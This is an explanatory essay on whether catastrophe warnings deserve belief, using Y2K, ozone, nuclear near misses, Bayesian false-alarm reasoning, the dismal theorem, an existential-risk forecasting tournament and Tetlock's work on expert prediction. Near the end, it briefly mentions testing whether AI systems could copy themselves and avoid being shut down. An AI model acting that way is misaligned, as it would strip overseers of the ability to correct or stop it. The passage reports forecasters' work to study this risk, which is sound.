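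The apocalyptic Y2K forecast was a false alarm, but the ordinary business problem was real, and programmers averted a good part of it. Even Quiggin's criticism exempts a few critical systems that must run without interruption. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the spending went on such systems. It is hard to resolve because neither the Australian nor the American government compared the costs with the benefits afterwards. Australia accounted for its programme in a 17-page report.

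### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the ozone layer and gradually destroy part of it over many decades. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring, a much worse loss than Molina and Rowland had expected. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting the production of CFCs and related gases, and they later tightened it into a near-total ban.

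Scientists confirmed the mechanism without relying on any forecast. In August and September 1987 they sent research aircraft into the ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. Negotiators in Montreal reached agreement shortly before the researchers announced these results, so governments acted on a well-supported theory without the decisive measurement. According to NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, air currents carry the gases upwards, and ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine and bromine atoms. In the Antarctic cold, the chlorine and bromine react on the particles of thin, high clouds in a way that lets them destroy ozone. The polar vortex, a ring of wind around the continent, holds the cold air in place.

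The comparison test is difficult to apply because all countries share one atmosphere, so scientists have instead used computer models to simulate a world without the treaty. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues ran a model in which production of the gases kept growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065 in the simulation, the world had lost two-thirds of its 1980 ozone, and summer sunburning radiation in the northern mid-latitudes had more than doubled.

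This simulation gives the best idea of the scale of the disaster, but its result depends on the assumed growth. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and without a treaty other governments might have passed similar laws once people began to suffer. The world without a treaty would probably have been less extreme than the simulated one. It would still have been dangerous, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and a later ban would have taken a long time to help.

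A more modest comparison needs fewer assumptions. NOAA reports that the 2026 ozone hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. It cites an estimate by Newman that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying gases had still been at the peak they reached around the year 2000.

A verdict on the treaty based on a single year's ozone hole would change almost every year. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The ozone deficit peaked that year at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually large polar vortex and says the ozone layer is still recovering.

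The amount of destructive gas in the air is a steadier guide. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of the substances. The old gases last so long that their level over Antarctica has fallen only about a third of the way back to what it was before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The same article cites the 2022 international assessment, which projected that, if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full successor to that assessment is scheduled for the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

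The ozone case also includes the partial failures one would expect if the danger was real. The clearest is that governments acted too late to prevent the Antarctic hole. Later gaps in the treaty's enforcement also had measurable effects on the atmosphere. After 2012, the level of CFC-11, a banned gas, fell only about half as fast as before, and researchers traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. The decline sped up again after the emissions were cut.

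Another gap in the treaty is its exemption for gases that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. The exemption assumes that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that the figure is typically 3.6 per cent, and production is rising. They project that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. The projection relies on the established chemistry, so it does not test that chemistry further, but it does show that the outcome still depends on what people do.

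Ozone depletion is a well-supported case of an averted disaster, although estimates of how bad it would have been come only from models. The evidence that people averted a disaster is much stronger for ozone than for the year 2000 computer bug, which did almost no harm even in places that had barely prepared.

### Nuclear war and the near misses

People have warned since 1945 that nuclear weapons will destroy civilisation, but no country has used one in war since that year. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) observe in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the foreign-policy institute Chatham House, that many people take this as proof that deterrence, or fear of retaliation, has kept the peace. Others think the world has been lucky. The three tests help much less here, because a full nuclear war would probably happen only once.

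Researchers cannot compare this world with one that has no nuclear weapons, so they have only the number of years without a nuclear war to go on. Two rival powers have had the bomb since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the next 77 years without one would have been about 3 in 10,000, so a risk that high is very hard to believe. At 1 per cent a year the chance would have been 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year 93 per cent. The record fits either of these lower figures reasonably well, but over the next century a 1 per cent annual risk would mean a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war, and a 0.1 per cent annual risk would mean a chance of about 10 per cent.

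The mechanism for a nuclear disaster is partly confirmed, since the bombs work and warning systems have repeatedly given false alarms of attack. The University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses* summarises a Chatham House study that found at least 13 occasions since 1962 when someone came close to using nuclear weapons.

*12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) begins with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had sent four submarines to the Atlantic, and by the paper's account each had authority to launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow. American ships dropped practice depth charges to make one of them surface. Crew members later recalled that the captain wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo and that a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Historians still argue about how close the captain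 came to firing it.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time in an alert. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

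These incidents are partial failures that refute any claim that an accidental nuclear war is impossible, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely one is. Optimists can point out that the safeguards held all 13 times, and that in Petrov's case Soviet commanders might have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack before acting. Others can reply that 13 successes are too few to be reassuring. If each incident had a one-in-five chance of ending in war, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all 13 passed safely. The record therefore cannot quite exclude a risk that high, although it fits a risk near zero better. The incidents also differed greatly in seriousness, and governments have probably kept others secret.

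Engineers estimate the risk of rare accidents by splitting them into steps. For an accidental nuclear war, they would multiply the number of false warnings a year by the chance that officers pass one on, the chance that leaders believe it and the chance that they then order a launch. Investigators with access to military records could count the false warnings and learn something about how officers handle them. But no leader has ever believed such a warning and had to decide whether to launch, so the last figure is a guess, and the estimate depends largely on it.

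Measures against the earlier steps are easier to justify. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications line in 1963, after their messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Like better sensors, such a line makes leaders less likely to act on a mistake, whether deterrence or luck kept the peace before.

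## Should past false alarms lower belief in the next warning?

Critics often answer a new warning with a list of old ones that proved wrong. In *the doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 describes the usual argument without endorsing it: people said that television would destroy reading and that machines would take textile workers' jobs, yet the world thrived, so we should distrust anyone who wants to halt a new technology. As an example, algon33 cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee.

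The argument from track record is that most past warnings of disaster were false and the new warning is of the same kind, so it is probably false too and a government can safely ignore it. The first claim is true of unqualified predictions of civilisation's collapse but not of Mazur's health alarms. Even where it is true, the rest of the argument does not automatically follow.

### How much a source's record matters

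Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a danger D and a warning W, it is:

P(D | W) = P(W | D) × P(D) / [P(W | D) × P(D) + P(W | not D) × P(not D)]

P(D) is the prior, the probability that the danger is real before anyone warns of it. P(W | D) is how often a source warns when a danger is real. P(W | not D) is the source's false-alarm rate, or how often it warns when there is no danger.

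Suppose 2 per cent of suspected dangers, or 20 in every 1,000, are real. Two sources each warn about 90 per cent of the real ones. An indiscriminate source also warns about 60 per cent of the rest, while a careful source warns about only 5 per cent.

| | Indiscriminate source | Careful source |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 20 real dangers | 18 | 18 |
| Warnings about the 980 unreal dangers | 588 | 49 |
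| Probability of danger after a warning | 3% | 27% |
| Probability of danger if the source is silent | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Both sources are equally good at spotting real dangers, so the difference between 3 and 27 per cent comes entirely from their false alarm rates. A poor record makes a warning nearly worthless as evidence of danger, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety. A warning from the indiscriminate source still raises the probability from 2 to 3 per cent, and one from a source that warned about everything would leave it at 2 per cent.

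People seldom know a source's false-alarm rate in advance, but they can learn about it from the source's mistakes. If a new source seems equally likely to be careful or indiscriminate, its first warning raises the probability of danger to about 5 per cent. If that warning proves false, the source is 92 per cent likely to be indiscriminate, and its next warning raises the probability of danger to only about 3 per cent. Silence is also evidence, so a source that raised one false alarm but stayed quiet about ten other unreal dangers is almost certainly careful. A list of someone's false alarms is therefore not enough to show a high false-alarm rate, because it omits the occasions when that person could have raised an alarm and did not.

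A false-alarm rate also applies only to the source or method that produced it. By 1987, when governments agreed to limit CFCs, the famines that Ehrlich predicted had not happened. That was a good reason to doubt Ehrlich's next forecast and some reason to doubt other people who extrapolated population growth in the same way, but it had no bearing on whether chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone.

If dramatic dangers usually turn out to be unreal, the next warning should start with a low prior, even if the earlier false alarms came from unrelated people. But a critic who has already used those false alarms to justify a prior of 2 per cent would count the same evidence twice by also using them to dismiss the person giving the warning. The kind of source is a better guide to that person's reliability. As a rough example, Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised institutions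 were more often true.

### Choosing the cases to compare

A reference class is the set of similar past cases on which a prior is based. An insurer estimating a driver's risk of a crash might use all the drivers in the same city. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that choosing different data might change such an estimate by 20 per cent, a difference an insurer can tolerate.

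How much past false alarms should lower belief in a warning that AI will destroy humanity depends almost entirely on the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. Of Mazur's health alarms, 58 per cent were valid, while none of the flat predictions that civilisation would collapse by a date now past came true. People who worry about AI often prefer a third class, the arrival of a more intelligent species, and point out that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents. Narayanan and Kapoor reject every class that forecasters have proposed for AI extinction, because none bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Their objection applies equally to the list of failed prophecies, which is also a reference class.

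Even an unbroken run of failures would not reduce the probability that the next warning is right to zero. If fifty independent predictions had all failed, a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent would still be compatible with the record. The predictions are also far from independent, because the people who make them copy one another, so fifty of them provide less evidence than fifty separate tests would.

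The best-known attack on the argument from track record is a 2024 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander was responding to people who argued that because fears about coffee had come to nothing, fears about AI would too. He called the imagined coffee disaster the "coffeepocalypse" and parodied the reasoning by arguing that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish, AI must be a fish.

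Alexander then looks for a better version of the argument. One possibility is that the coffee story reminds people of a general pattern, that panics usually come to nothing. He replies that people have also worried too little, about tobacco, leaded petrol and the tensions in Europe before the First World War, so anyone who relies on the pattern has to show that needless panic is more common than complacency. Another possibility is that the story is one small piece of evidence among many, in which case its value depends on how the speaker found it. It would count for a little if it came from an unbiased survey of past fears, but if the speaker went looking for a foolish fear, it shows only that at least one exists.

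He also concedes that his own side argues the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against calling superintelligence impossible, until he noticed that it has the same form as the coffee argument.

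His criticism works against arguments from a single anecdote, but it is weaker against a count of past alarms. He suggests that nobody has compared the number of needless panics with the number of justified ones, and that doing so may be impossible. Mazur made part of this comparison for health alarms, though his list could not include dangers that nobody had warned about. The halibut parody also leaves out cases where the old and new warnings share an author or a method, and past failures are most informative in those cases.

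### Forecasts that no one could survive to confirm

Extinction is a special case, as Bostrom and Ord point out, because nobody would be left to record a correct forecast. If 100 planets each faced a 10 per cent risk of extinction per century, and another 100 faced a risk of 0.1 per cent, about 35 of the dangerous planets and 99 of the safe ones would still have inhabitants after ten centuries. Historians on every one of those planets would find that all past forecasts of extinction had failed, so the inhabitants could not use the failures to work out which kind of planet they lived on.

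Philosophers still disagree about whether survival is itself evidence of safety. More of the safe planets have inhabitants, so perhaps someone who finds themselves alive should favour safety by 99 to 35. The opposing view is that nobody could have observed anything except survival, so nobody learns from it. Even if survival counts as evidence, ten centuries of it shift the odds by less than a factor of three.

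This undermines one reason for complacency but gives no reason for alarm. It also matters less for dangers that also occur on a smaller scale. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers can estimate how often a civilisation-ending asteroid would strike, although no one has seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Data from nuclear weapons tests help researchers estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. No one has established a similar relationship between small failures of AI systems and a loss of control over them.

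### When a small probability is enough

A 3 per cent probability is a poor reason to believe a warning, but it can be a good reason to act on it. The earlier comparison of risk and cost assumed that a measure would prevent the whole loss. Most measures remove only part of the risk, so a fuller version of the rule is to act if:

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Here *L* is the total loss and *r* is the share of the risk the measure removes. As before, *p* is the probability and *C* is the cost.

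A source's record matters most when the proposed precaution is expensive. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. The precaution is worth $30 billion after a warning from the indiscriminate source, with *p* at 3 per cent, and about $270 billion after one from the careful source, with *p* at 27 per cent. If it costs $1 billion, the government should take it after either warning, because it is worth taking at any probability above 0.1 per cent. If it costs $100 billion, the government should take it only after a warning from the careful source.

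Even this version fails if the imagined loss is large enough. Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each gives a loss of $8,000 trillion. A billion-dollar measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile once the chance of extinction reached 1 in 800,000, and no one could establish from a forecaster's record that the risk was smaller than that. Some people also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, which lowers the threshold much further. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite.

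The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions create risks of their own. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strong precautionary principle would forbid every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk of harm. In his view, the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. He accepts a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody knows, provided that governments also consider what the precautions cost.

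Adding Sunstein's objection to the rule means subtracting *q* × *M* from the benefit, where *q* is the probability that the precaution itself causes a disaster and *M* is the size of that disaster. If a precaution halves a 1 per cent risk of losing $10 trillion but creates a 0.5 per cent risk of losing the same amount, the gain disappears. Assuming a larger loss does not restore the gain if the precaution could cause that loss too. For example, one person may warn that advanced AI will end civilisation, and another that civilisation will end without it. If both treat the loss as infinite, the rule supports opposite policies.

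### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman derived the problem of overwhelming losses from ordinary economic theory. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he begins with the bell-shaped normal distribution. Its tails thin so quickly that extreme outcomes hardly affect the average, but using it requires knowing how widely outcomes vary. Anyone who has to estimate that spread from limited data should use the Student-t distribution instead. It looks almost the same in the middle but has "fat" tails, meaning that probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

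Economists also usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the less they have, and that its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Weitzman's result comes from combining these assumptions. As the scale of a disaster grows, its probability falls like a power of the scale, but the value of an extra unit of consumption to the survivors rises exponentially. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power-law decline, so the expected value of setting aside one more unit for the future is infinite.

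To keep the expected value of an extra unit of consumption from being infinite, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He ties this minimum to a parameter, λ, which measures how much consumption people would give up for a lower risk of death. Under what he calls the dismal theorem, the expected value grows without limit as λ rises, however much data people have collected.

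In the version of the model that Weitzman uses for illustration, being alive at today's level of consumption is worth λ units of welfare more than death, and cutting consumption to a fraction *c* of that level reduces welfare by 1/*c* − 1 units. If λ is 1,000, a 0.5 per cent chance of a life-ending catastrophe means an expected loss of 5 units. Cutting consumption to one-sixth reduces welfare by the same amount, so society should be willing to give up five-sixths of its consumption to remove the risk.

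That answer depends heavily on λ. Studies of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a value of about 100, which would lower the acceptable sacrifice to a third of consumption. A value of 10,000 would raise it to 98 per cent. Weitzman presumed that the value for all of civilisation was much higher than 100, but he could not say what it was.

He called the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and asked whether applying it literally would freeze all progress. He also noted that remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, have fat tails of their own. He thought different threats deserved different responses. He worried less about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tested countless mutations and few of them could spread in the wild. He also worried less about asteroids because astronomers know roughly how often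 they strike.

He considered climate change worse because so little evidence ruled out extreme outcomes. Averaging 22 studies available in 2007, he found about a 5 per cent chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, judged it very likely that the warming would be between 2°C and 5°C. Better evidence had lowered the estimated chance of extreme warming, though data alone can never reduce it to zero.

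The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that fat tails alone do not produce the dismal result. The tails must be very fat or people very averse to risk, and the harm from losing consumption must grow without limit. He thinks this last assumption is unrealistic. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a number written as 10 followed by a million zeros. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

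Nordhaus uses building rules near an earthquake fault to explain when rare events should control policy. Planners might forbid building within 100 metres of the fault, based on the worst earthquake expected in a century, then repeat the analysis for the worst in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. Usually the safe distance soon stops changing much. Under the conditions of the dismal theorem, it would keep growing, to 200 metres, then 400 metres and beyond, so there would be no best rule. Nordhaus looked for this pattern in two databases of past falls in consumption and found that their tails were not fat enough to produce it. He concludes that there is "no loaded gun" so far, but that planners should still take rare disasters seriously.

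His evidence from economic history has the same limitation as the record of failed extinction forecasts, because it includes no collapse so complete that nobody kept accounts afterwards. He also argues that a terrible risk affects policy only if some policy can reduce it, a condition missing from Weitzman's theorem. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their tail risk would be irrelevant to the decision, just as a measure with *r* at zero is worthless however large the loss.

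Weitzman already argued in 2009 that replacing infinity with a large finite number does not solve the practical problem, because the answer then depends on an arbitrary limit. The range from a third of consumption to 98 per cent supports this point. Restating his argument, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Nordhaus's objections weaken the infinite result more than the basic idea that leaving out disasters because they are unlikely can make an analysis badly wrong.

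### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters have no close precedents to base an estimate on, and no reliable theory like the one astronomers use for asteroids. They have to rely on personal judgement, which would deserve some trust if they had a good record on similar questions.

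A forecaster's record on everyday questions cannot justify trusting their estimates of tiny risks, because it hardly shows whether they exaggerate them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, and about a trillion with the Brier score, another common measure. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to err on the high side.

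Because they consider the probabilities unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They argue partly on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their probability estimates. Weitzman instead places the burden of proof on anyone who leaves the worst outcomes out of the calculation. Neither rule follows from the statistics alone. If the probabilities are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, the risk may also be higher than people think, and their own claim that restrictions would probably increase it has no firmer basis than the estimates they reject.

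### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to obtain such probabilities was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and finally debated them in mixed groups. They could earn money by writing persuasive arguments and by accurately predicting other people's forecasts.

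The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

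Few people changed their minds during the debates. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that their general outlook, as well as the evidence on each danger, affected their answers. The experts were also an unusual group, as about 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. The wording of the question may have affected the experts and superforecasters less, but nobody has shown how much less.

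*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of future biological catastrophes, though it notes that they may be wrong and that the two groups disagree substantially.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's results for the 38 short-term questions it could score by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups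 were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat the trend rule.

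The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose view of the long-term risks to trust. It found no significant correlation between how well participants predicted the next few years and how worried they were about 2100. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who uses estimates of long-term risk should prefer the superforecasters' figures. Accuracy could still prove useful, because only 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and the next large group will not have one until 2030.

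In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when they could soon have been proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. The disagreement may therefore reflect a tendency to look for confirming evidence when there is less risk of being proved wrong, although the forecasts also fit an honest belief that the danger will come from systems nobody has built yet.

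In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. They also agreed that AI able to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work would probably arrive by 2100. But they had chosen different reference classes. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what more intelligent species have done to less intelligent ones.

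The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the participants' views.

Some of the sceptics nevertheless thought the risk deserved a serious response. One called a 1 per cent risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most of humanity dying. But the difference does matter for expensive measures. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion loss, a government should accept the $1 billion measure at either group's estimate, but the $100 billion measure only at the worried group's estimate.

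Catastrophe narratives persist partly for rational reasons. People can reasonably take a new warning seriously after many others have proved false if it comes from a different source with its own evidence, or if the precaution is a small burden compared with the possible loss. But they have much less reason to keep believing a forecaster who has repeatedly been wrong about the same subject.

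## Why do failed predictions seldom discredit the people who made them?

Forecasters who have been badly wrong about their own subject often keep their confidence and their audience. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s. Once the outcomes were known, he asked the experts how they interpreted them.

### How experts explain a miss

Tetlock reported some of these follow-up interviews in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). A belief-system defence is an argument that lets a forecaster keep a theory after its prediction has failed. In the paper's second study, professional observers of world politics forecast events five years ahead. Specialists on the Soviet Union, for instance, estimated in 1988 how likely the Communist Party was to stay in power. Five years later, Tetlock asked them to explain the outcome.

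The experts who had been wrong seldom blamed their theories. Some said they had been almost right. Anyone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to survive could point to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded if the plotters had been more competent. Others said that only the timing was off, or that politics is too unpredictable for one missed forecast to mean much. Experts who preferred simple explanations and quick conclusions were especially likely to say they had been almost right.

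Any of these defences may be true. Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point, so a forecaster who had given independence an even chance had made a reasonable forecast. But experts use the defences selectively. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the 2005 book from the project, that hardly anyone excused a rival's failed prediction as a near miss. Forecasters who had at first trusted their own skill ended up sounding like radical sceptics about forecasting.

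The most important defence of failed catastrophe predictions is "I made the right mistake", meaning that it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted his scoring to give credit for this defence, but the experts who used it still scored worse than their colleagues. The defence can justify taking a precaution, but not calling an unlikely disaster probable.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

The project ran for 20 years and gathered 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, according to the journalist David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. On average, the experts were barely more accurate than if they had given each outcome the same chance. They did far better than undergraduates, but worse than simply assuming that recent trends would continue.

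Style of thinking affected accuracy more than years of experience, which made little difference. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two types of thinker. "Foxes", who combine many small ideas and more readily admit doubt, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea.

Foxes also changed their minds more than hedgehogs did. Tetlock had asked experts beforehand how likely each outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. With those answers, he could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a surprise should change their confidence in their own view. Collins reports that foxes made about 59 per cent of the required change and hedgehogs 19 per cent. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed their confidence in the wrong direction.

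Suppose an expert is 80 per cent sure of a theory, and an event happens that had a 20 per cent chance if the theory was right and an 80 per cent chance if it was wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the expert's confidence should fall to 50 per cent. A typical fox's confidence would fall to about 62 per cent and a typical hedgehog's to about 74. At that rate, the hedgehog would need five such surprises in a row to reach 50 per cent, when confidence should by then be below 0.5 per cent.

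Many experts also remembered assigning a higher probability to the actual outcome than they had at the time, and people who think they were right see no reason to revise their beliefs.

Popular accounts often exaggerate these results. Collins cites the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock left out easy questions on which experts would have done well. The experts also had little at stake when they filled in the survey. *Long range subjective probability* later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 after they came due in 2022. It argues that reviewers eager to expose false expertise overstated how badly the experts had done. On its slower-moving questions, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

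### Attention without penalties

Optimists forecast nearly as badly as pessimists. Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* compares the ten-year forecasts that "boomsters" and "doomsters" made between 1985 and 2005. The boomsters gave their optimistic scenarios a 65 per cent probability, and 15 per cent came true. The doomsters gave their pessimistic ones 70 per cent, and 12 per cent came true. The predicted disasters that did not happen included the break-ups of Canada, India, Nigeria and Belgium.

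One of Tetlock's examples of a boom forecast is a Dow Jones share index of 36,000. James Glassman and Kevin Hassett made that number famous in a 1999 book, predicting that the index would get there within about five years. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021. They could call themselves right but early, just as a forecaster of famine can, but readers who had borrowed money to buy shares in 1999 would have been ruined long before. A prediction that may come true at any time gives no guidance on when to act. Epstein similarly argues that in the quarrel behind the bet on metal prices, both Ehrlich and his optimistic opponent Julian Simon became more dogmatic as they gathered evidence for their own side.

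Tetlock argues that the media reward the wrong people, because a producer who wants viewers will choose a guest who predicts that radicals will seize an oil kingdom over one who expects little change. In a passage of his book reproduced in Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, experts who habitually weighed one consideration against another were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). These correlations are modest, and the second accounts for only about 8 per cent of the differences in attention. Tetlock adds that causation probably runs both ways, since overconfident people may also seek publicity.

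So fame is a weak sign that a forecaster is bad. Nobody was tracking accuracy, and people remember a bold forecaster's hits more easily than the misses. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock conceded that hedgehogs probably made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous fifty years, even though they were less accurate on average. He also pointed out that hedgehogs usually belong to political movements. Other members of a movement share the forecaster's theory and have their own reasons to excuse its failures.

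### Ehrlich's honours

In 1990, the year he lost the bet, Paul Ehrlich won a MacArthur Fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards in fields without a Nobel. Critics often cite these honours as proof that alarmists face no consequences for being wrong.

The Crafoord Prize is poor evidence for that. According to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), the academy honoured his research on the "dynamics and genetics of fragmented populations", meaning how animals and plants survive when their habitat is broken into patches. Ehrlich had studied butterflies for decades, and a 1964 paper he wrote with Peter Raven established the study of how species such as caterpillars and their food plants shape each other's evolution. A committee of biologists had no reason to withhold credit for that work because he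 was wrong about Indian agriculture. The bet could not have counted for much with either jury, since it ran until that autumn, but it had been clear for years that the famine forecast had failed.

His other awards are harder to separate from his campaigning. They include the Tyler Prize for Environmental Achievement, the Heinz Award for the Environment and a United Nations environment prize, all shared with his wife and co-author Anne. They honoured his public work on the environment, of which *The Population Bomb* was the best-known part. The judges may have thought that the cause was right even if the dates were wrong, or that the book had done good by drawing attention to it. Either view would have let them honour him without disputing that his forecast had failed.

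Television treated him similarly. After an hour-long interview about the book on the *Tonight Show*, he returned dozens of times to discuss subjects such as racism, nuclear war and immigration. Stanford University's obituary mentions the book's dire predictions but not whether they came true.

Ehrlich used a strong version of the "right, but early" defense. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), he and Anne Ehrlich wrote that perhaps the most serious flaw in *The Population Bomb* was that it had been "much too optimistic about the future". A reader who accepts this can treat the famines he predicted as delayed.

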